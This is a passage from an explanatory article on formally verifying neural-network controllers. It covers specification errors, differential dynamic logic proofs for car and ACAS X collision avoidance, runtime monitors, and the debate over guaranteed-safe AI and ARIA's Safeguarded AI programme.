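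Daggitt and colleagues built a language, also called Vehicle, in which engineers write the specification once, in physical units. Their example is a car driving in a changing crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. The controller receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

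In each step, the car moves sideways by its velocity plus the wind speed. The next movement therefore equals the last one plus the controller's adjustment and the change in the wind:

next position = 2·(current position) − (previous position) + adjustment + wind change

The controller has only readings, so its estimate of the first two terms can be wrong by 2·0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The wind can add 1. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, which leaves 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. With s for the current reading and r for the previous one, the network therefore has to satisfy

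−1.25 < adjustment + 2·s − r < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. The extra 0.25 allows for sensor error at the edge of the road.

The conversion code adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8. Vehicle translates the condition into the scaled inputs x1 and x2 and produces two queries for Marabou, both of which restrict the inputs to between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Marabou searches for a case where adjustment + 16·x1 − 8·x2 is at least 5.25 in one query and at most 2.75 in the other. A road engineer can check the figure of 3.25 metres but would be unlikely to notice an error in its scaled value, 0.90625.

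Vehicle also translates the specification into a training objective and into a statement for the proof assistant Agda, where Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car stays on the road. They have machine-checked proofs that the translations for training and for Marabou are sound, but no such proof for the Agda translation. The Agda proof also assumes that Vehicle is correct when it reports that Marabou verified the network. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network afterwards.

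Vehicle doesn't generate the code that runs in the car. If that code divides by 10 where the specification divides by 8, the proof covers a different controller from the one in the car. Vehicle also accepts only the linear conditions that Marabou can handle.

Yes-or-no inputs cause a milder mismatch. When 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes", specifications often allow every number in between, because handling the two cases separately makes verification much slower. As Cordeiro and colleagues note, a value such as 0.97 then has no meaning. A verifier may report a violation at an input that can never occur, but any proof it finds still covers both 0 and 1.

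### Specifications that hold for every network

A claim of the form "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))" is vacuously true whenever no x satisfies P. Suppose an engineer requires x1 to lie between 0 and 1 but leaves in an old line that requires it to be at least 2. A sound and complete verifier will return "holds" for this specification, whatever the network does.

Mistakes in the output condition can have the same effect. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation, which for the car is a value of at least 1.25 *or* at most −1.25. If someone writes "and" instead, no number satisfies the query, and every network passes. This mistake is easy to miss because a robustness specification for a single image can be a couple of thousand lines long. Roy and colleagues add that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal definition of what a query means, so nobody could prove that a program generates the right query.

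Engineers can check whether any input satisfies the input condition P by replacing the output condition with one that is never true and running the verifier again. If the verifier still reports that the property holds, no input satisfies P.

This check doesn't help if P describes a non-empty set that contains no real inputs. For example, if the toy controller's sensors always send unscaled readings between 2 and 5, none of them lies in the unit square. Engineers can find this out by counting how many recorded readings satisfy P. Geng and colleagues did the equivalent with their patterns and found that, with δ = 0.90, only 24 of the 892 test images of a 5 follow the pattern for that digit. A proof about that pattern would therefore cover less than 3% of those images.

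### Ways to test a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program. The simplest way is to list results known to be bad and check that the specification forbids them. If a valve opening of 6 would also flood the tank, this test shows that the range [4, 5] is too narrow. *SpecRL* (2026) automates the idea for programs in Dafny. It trains a language model to write specifications and rewards it for those that reject wrong results.

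Another test is to damage the network and see whether verification fails. If the toy network's last step becomes y = 5·v2 − v1, the output at (0, 1) is 4 and the verifier finds the violation. If it becomes y = 2·v2 + v1, the output never exceeds 3 in the unit square, so the specification still holds. The engineers then have to decide whether that change matters. If it does, the specification needs another condition.

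Two people can also formalise the same requirement independently and use a solver to find cases where their versions differ. If one forbids outputs from 4 to 5 and the other forbids everything from 4 upwards, the solver can produce the output 6, which only the second version forbids. This check misses the error if both people misunderstood the requirement in the same way.

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the relevant failure. The archive-reading bug in lean-zip, for instance, was in a part of the program that nobody had written a theorem about. Cade Metz of The New York Times similarly argues that the designers of verified software cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

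### Specifications drafted by AI models

Language models can now write many of the proofs, so the specification is a larger share of what people still have to check. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 82% in Dafny. On pure Dafny verification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year. The benchmark tested results against the specifications provided, so these figures are not evidence that the specifications were right.

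A language model can also write the specification. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models on 303 functions, each with three kinds of input. Of the 2,727 results, 31.4% passed the verifier. The rate was 24.6% when the models started from a plain-language description and 39.9% with the most complete formal input.

A specification can pass the verifier without matching what was intended. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) considers models that receive both a written requirement and code that may contain a bug. A faithful specification describes what the code ought to do, so it should pass if the code is correct and fail if the code is wrong. A model that only describes the code it sees would get a pass in both cases. *VerusEval* (2026) also evaluates specifications by more than whether the verifier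 accepts them.

None of the success rates above measures how often a specification misses its author's intention, but another figure comes closer. According to *Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (2025), a tool called Req2Spec correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch. Req2Spec is older than current language models, so this rate may not apply to them.

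Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that turning what users want into checkable specifications is now the key challenge for AI-written software. He recommends different levels of effort for different needs, from a few tests that rule out likely misunderstandings to complete specifications. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model first rewrites each requirement as a readable formal document. People can compare this document with the original before the model generates anything for the verifier, though the check depends on how carefully they read.

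### What engineers can specify exactly

Critics of verification for learned systems can cite much of this evidence. For a network that recognises objects, the property that matters depends on human judgement, and the available substitutes for it cover too few inputs or the wrong ones. Daggitt and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that their method is not currently easy to apply to images or language because these fields lack clearly defined criteria for correctness.

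Defenders reply that many useful properties of controllers don't have this problem. The engineers of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for example, wrote nine exact properties for its networks. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives the example of a car following another that travels at constant speed. If the following car is closing the gap at speed v and brakes at rate B, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before their speeds match. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. The network is required to brake at rate B or harder if the gap is greater than this distance, which provably prevents a collision.

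The example also shows how an exact specification can miss what people want. The specification requires the car to brake hard whenever the gap is large enough, even if the other car is a kilometre ahead. Komendantskaya presents the example as a simplified case in which the network imitates a controller that always brakes. A practical specification would have to let the car keep driving when that is safe.

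Daggitt and colleagues, who defend verification, hope to design systems in which only a few safety-critical properties, such as staying on the road, are proved, while the network learns the rest of good driving from data. This is a good use of verification when instruments supply the inputs directly. If the following car instead measures the gap with a camera and a second network, the braking proof relies on that network to recognise the car in front, and nobody can write a formula that defines correct recognition.

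## Assumptions about the world outside the network

The rule for the following car prevents a collision only if the car in front keeps a constant speed and the brakes work as well as the rule assumes. Both conditions concern the cars rather than the network, and they belong to hypothesis 5 of the conditional. A proof about the whole system has to state such assumptions as equations, because each controller output changes the world that supplies the next input.

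### Contracts and invariants

Theorems about controlled systems usually have this form:

If the system starts in a permitted state, the environment obeys the assumed equations, and the controller meets its contract, then the system never enters an unsafe state.

The contract states which actions the controller may take in each state. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such theorems, and KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for it. According to Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, KeYmaera X has helped to verify ground robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision avoidance system. In this logic, the theorem looks like this:

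start → [(controller; motion)*] safe

The semicolon means "followed by", the star means "any number of times", and the square brackets mean that "safe" is true after every possible run of the program inside them. The motion follows differential equations, which describe how fast each quantity changes. A run can end at any point during the motion, so the theorem covers every moment of a journey, including those between the controller's decisions.

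The usual proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true during every round of control and motion, and rules out unsafe states. For the following car, with gap p, closing speed v and hardest braking B, the braking distance is v²/(2B) as before, so the margin is

m = p − v²/(2B).

The invariant is m > 0. While the car brakes at B, the gap shrinks at rate v. The braking distance, v²/(2B), shrinks at the same rate, because v falls by B every second and 2·v·B/(2B) = v. The margin m therefore stays constant.

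A contract can also allow other actions when the margin is large enough. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a contract of this kind. In a simple version, the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds and has three choices:

- It may always brake at B.
- It may keep its speed if p > v·T + v²/(2B).
- It may accelerate at A if p > v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B).

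Suppose the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, B is 5 and A is 2 metres per second squared, and T is 1 second. The car may then keep its speed if the gap is more than 20 metres and accelerate if it is more than 25.4 metres. Unlike the earlier specification, this contract does not require the car to brake for a vehicle a kilometre ahead.

The safety proof is another induction, over the controller's decisions. The margin is positive at the start. If it is positive when the controller makes a decision, every permitted choice keeps it positive until the next decision. The margin therefore stays positive for a journey of any length, so the gap never reaches zero. By contrast, many tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings cover only a fixed period, which Teuber and colleagues say is typically seconds rather than minutes or hours.

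The induction step uses the assumption that the car in front keeps its speed. If that car brakes, the margin can shrink even while the following car brakes at B, and the theorem no longer applies.

Finding an invariant can be difficult, so researchers sometimes train a second network to serve as one, much as the TorchLean experiment trained a function alongside its controller. Teuber and colleagues report that, for continuous motion, such learned functions had been verified only for simple linear controllers.

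### What the ACAS X proofs assume

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. It advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) set out to prove when this advice prevents a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

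ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores that divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions. This was too large to verify directly. Jeannin and colleagues instead derived a safe region for each piece of advice, made up of the positions and velocities from which following it prevents a near collision. They proved in KeYmaera X that no near collision occurs as long as the system gives advice only inside its safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a one-line form of the theorem, shown here with L for the safe region:

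(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

In each round, the system either issues new advice that passes the test ?L or keeps the old advice (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration (acc), and both aircraft fly on (motion). The condition nocol means the aircraft are not too close.

The full set of proofs relies on these assumptions:

- Neither aircraft changes its horizontal velocity, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, also keeps a constant vertical speed.
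- The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds of most advice, or within 3 seconds if the system strengthens earlier advice.
- The pilot then accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more, or at a third or more for strengthened advice.
- The pilot's aircraft never exceeds a limit on vertical acceleration, usually half of gravity.
- There is only one intruder.

The numbers appear as symbols in the proofs, so the theorems still hold if the designers change them.

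Small changes in the assumptions about the pilot can greatly change how often advice qualifies as safe. Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. If the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. The advice is safe if the aircraft are still more than 500 feet apart horizontally at that point. If the pilot is instead allowed 5 seconds to respond, the proof has to cover the worst case, in which the pilot accelerates downwards at half of gravity during those seconds. The aircraft then takes about 45 seconds in total to get 100 feet above its starting height. With this delay allowed, the theorem covers more pilots, but the advice qualifies as safe in far fewer encounters.

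The designers of ACAS X told Jeannin and colleagues that their first safe regions were too restrictive. Early in an encounter, the system often gives mild advice such as "do not climb", which disturbs the pilot less, and corrects it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a second test, which also accepts advice if later advice can still prevent a near collision.

They then compared the tests with the real table at all 648 billion states for which it stores scores. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of 10 machines with 48 processor cores each. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the tests but other advice would have passed. They found cases where the table's advice conflicted with their theorem, though some may be harmless because the tests can reject safe advice.

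The comparison also does not verify the states in which it found no fault. It assumed perfect knowledge, but the running system's sensors measure positions imperfectly, and the system interpolates between the stored states. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models an encounter between two aircraft as a game in which the pilots decide independently. The intruder may change its vertical speed, or in one version its horizontal direction, within stated limits. The theorems guarantee that the other pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, but not that every way of following the advice will avoid one. Such proofs need some limit on the intruder, because nobody can prove that an aircraft will escape one that can outmanoeuvre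 it.

### From a proved contract to a neural controller

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and networks that imitate it are the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used them to test Reluplex, a forerunner of Marabou. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and returns either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example of the benchmark's nine properties, which is that the network does not return "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

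Such a property restricts each answer separately. A network could satisfy this one by alternating between "strong left" and "strong right", and the aircraft might still fly almost straight towards the intruder. Ruling this out requires a proof about how the aircraft moves between answers.

Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, obtains that proof from a contract that someone has already verified. It works as follows:

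1. Take a contract proved in differential dynamic logic, together with its invariant.
2. Use a program called ModelPlex to turn the contract into a formula that is true of exactly the permitted combinations of state and action.
3. Ask a neural network verifier to search for a state inside the invariant where the network's action makes the formula false.
4. If there is none, put the network in place of the original controller in the theorem.

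The last step is sound because the network takes only actions that the contract permits, so every run of the system with the network is one that the original proof covered. The verifier never has to analyse the differential equations.

The search in step 3 is difficult for ordinary verifiers because the car's contract contains v², while tools such as Marabou accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight pieces, run an ordinary verifier and then check every apparent violation against the exact formula. For the car, a complete analysis took 47 to 300 seconds. In the aircraft study, the method reduced the number of separate queries from as many as 39 trillion to about 19,000.

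That study used networks with 6 hidden layers of 45 neurons each, which give vertical advice like that of ACAS X. The contract, from Jeannin and colleagues, covered an intruder in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft and between 6 and 40 seconds from a near collision. The table gives the results for each piece of previous advice.

| Previous advice | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
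|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

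In one counterexample, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then tells the pilot to descend at that rate, and a near collision occurs 6 seconds later.

The two "safe" results, for "do not climb" and "do not descend", are limited. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, an incomplete search found counterexamples to both. They also left out the "clear of conflict" output, so the results do not rule out a network that fails to warn the pilot when it should. The tool also relies on exact arithmetic and on nnenum, one of the verifiers that gave incorrect results in the 2026 contest.

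Verification failures are still informative. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but their analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. They found this problem only through verification.

### Monitors that check the assumptions

An engineer can also check the contract and the assumptions while the system runs. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex derives two kinds of monitor from a proved theorem. A controller monitor checks whether the contract permits the controller's chosen action. A model monitor checks whether the latest measurements are possible under the environment's equations. If either check fails, a simple backup controller can take over, which for the car would brake at B.

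A controller monitor can make an unverified network safe to use by blocking any action outside the contract. It treats the network as a black box, so the network's size hardly matters. Fulton and Platzer applied this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In their method, Justified Speculative Control, the learner may try only permitted actions while the measurements fit the equations. When the measurements stop fitting, the proof no longer shows that those actions are safe, so the learner may try others.

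As long as both monitors pass and the measurements are accurate, the theorem applies to what has happened so far. A failed check shows that an assumption was false, but the warning can come too late. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, with the same numbers for the car as before. Under the contract, the following car may keep its speed, and the equations predict a gap of 20 metres after one second. But the car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so the sensor measures 17 metres. The monitor reports a violation and the backup controller brakes. By then the gap is closing at 16 metres per second, and the following car will crash because it needs 25.6 metres, even if the car in front stops braking immediately.

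Checking ten times a second would help, but after a tenth of a second the gap differs from the prediction by only 3 centimetres. A monitor sensitive enough to detect that difference would also react to ordinary sensor noise, so the car would often brake unnecessarily.

Some sensor faults never trigger a model monitor. If a distance sensor always reads 5 metres too high, its readings change exactly as the equations predict. With a true gap of 17 metres, it reports 22, and the controller may keep its speed for another second. If it does, the true gap shrinks to 7 metres, but the car needs 10 to avoid a collision. Detecting the sensor's error requires an independent measurement of the gap.

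The backup controller also needs a safe action to take. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a controller for a power grid may have no action that is safe in every situation. Engineers then have to prove that the system switches to the backup while a safe action still exists, and that proof again depends on equations for the environment.

### The dispute over general AI

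Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems far more capable than a vehicle controller. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people can control such systems only by building them with proofs that they meet safety requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general framework that requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of the acceptable effects; and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the car, the world model would be the equations of motion, the specification would be the absence of collisions, and the verifier would be KeYmaera X together with a network verifier.

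Andrew Dickson and other critics object mainly to the world model. In a 2024 essay, Dickson argued that the AI threats people fear most involve systems that nobody can model accurately enough, such as human bodies and societies. For example, proving that a machine for making DNA can never produce a dangerous virus would require predicting what any DNA sequence does inside a person. The car's equations need two numbers, while this prediction would involve countless interacting molecules, most of which nobody can measure. Open computer networks raise a similar problem because new programs and users constantly join them.

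Defenders reply that a world model can be conservative, allowing a range of possibilities wide enough to include the real one, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. Cleaveland and colleagues did this by letting the intruder make any manoeuvre within its limits. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann likewise calls for models that can express uncertainty even where nobody can assign probabilities.

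Allowing for a range of human responses works only if the range is narrow enough to leave something provable. In the ACAS X example, allowing for a slow pilot who first does the wrong thing increased the time needed from about 6 seconds to 45. People who read an AI system's messages can respond in far more ways than a pilot. If a model of their behavior allows every response, some will be harmful and no message will be provably safe, but if it excludes the harmful ones, the proof assumes much of what it was supposed to show.

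A more modest proposal is to seek guarantees only in limited domains. Ammann's examples include balancing an energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. She also cites a US military research programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence that proofs can improve security in practice, but the verified parts were conventional software, and the attackers could try only the attacks they thought of.

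The aircraft proofs support the case for using proofs in limited domains, since they revealed dangerous advice in carefully designed systems. But even though an encounter between two aircraft takes only a few variables to describe, the "safe" results for networks still depended on the intruder flying level. No comparable proofs exist for a general-purpose assistant, so the critics are right about current methods.

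### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest attempt to test these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. An AI "gatekeeper" would allow another system's action only after verifying that the action was safe. Its organisers hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

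ARIA has since changed direction twice. It had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but Dalrymple cancelled the selection of that team in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

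ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the earlier plan relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

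The change does not settle the dispute with the critics, because these reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, not a failed attempt to model the physical world. But it postpones much of the evidence that could settle the dispute. The first-round projects on physical systems continue to their planned end. Researchers on one project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Ammann still lists neural controllers among the systems the tools should eventually handle, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

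The programme also funds tools that help people examine specifications and the assumptions behind them, for instance by looking for unstated assumptions and unusual cases. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system. These attacks can expose false assumptions that no proof checker would detect.
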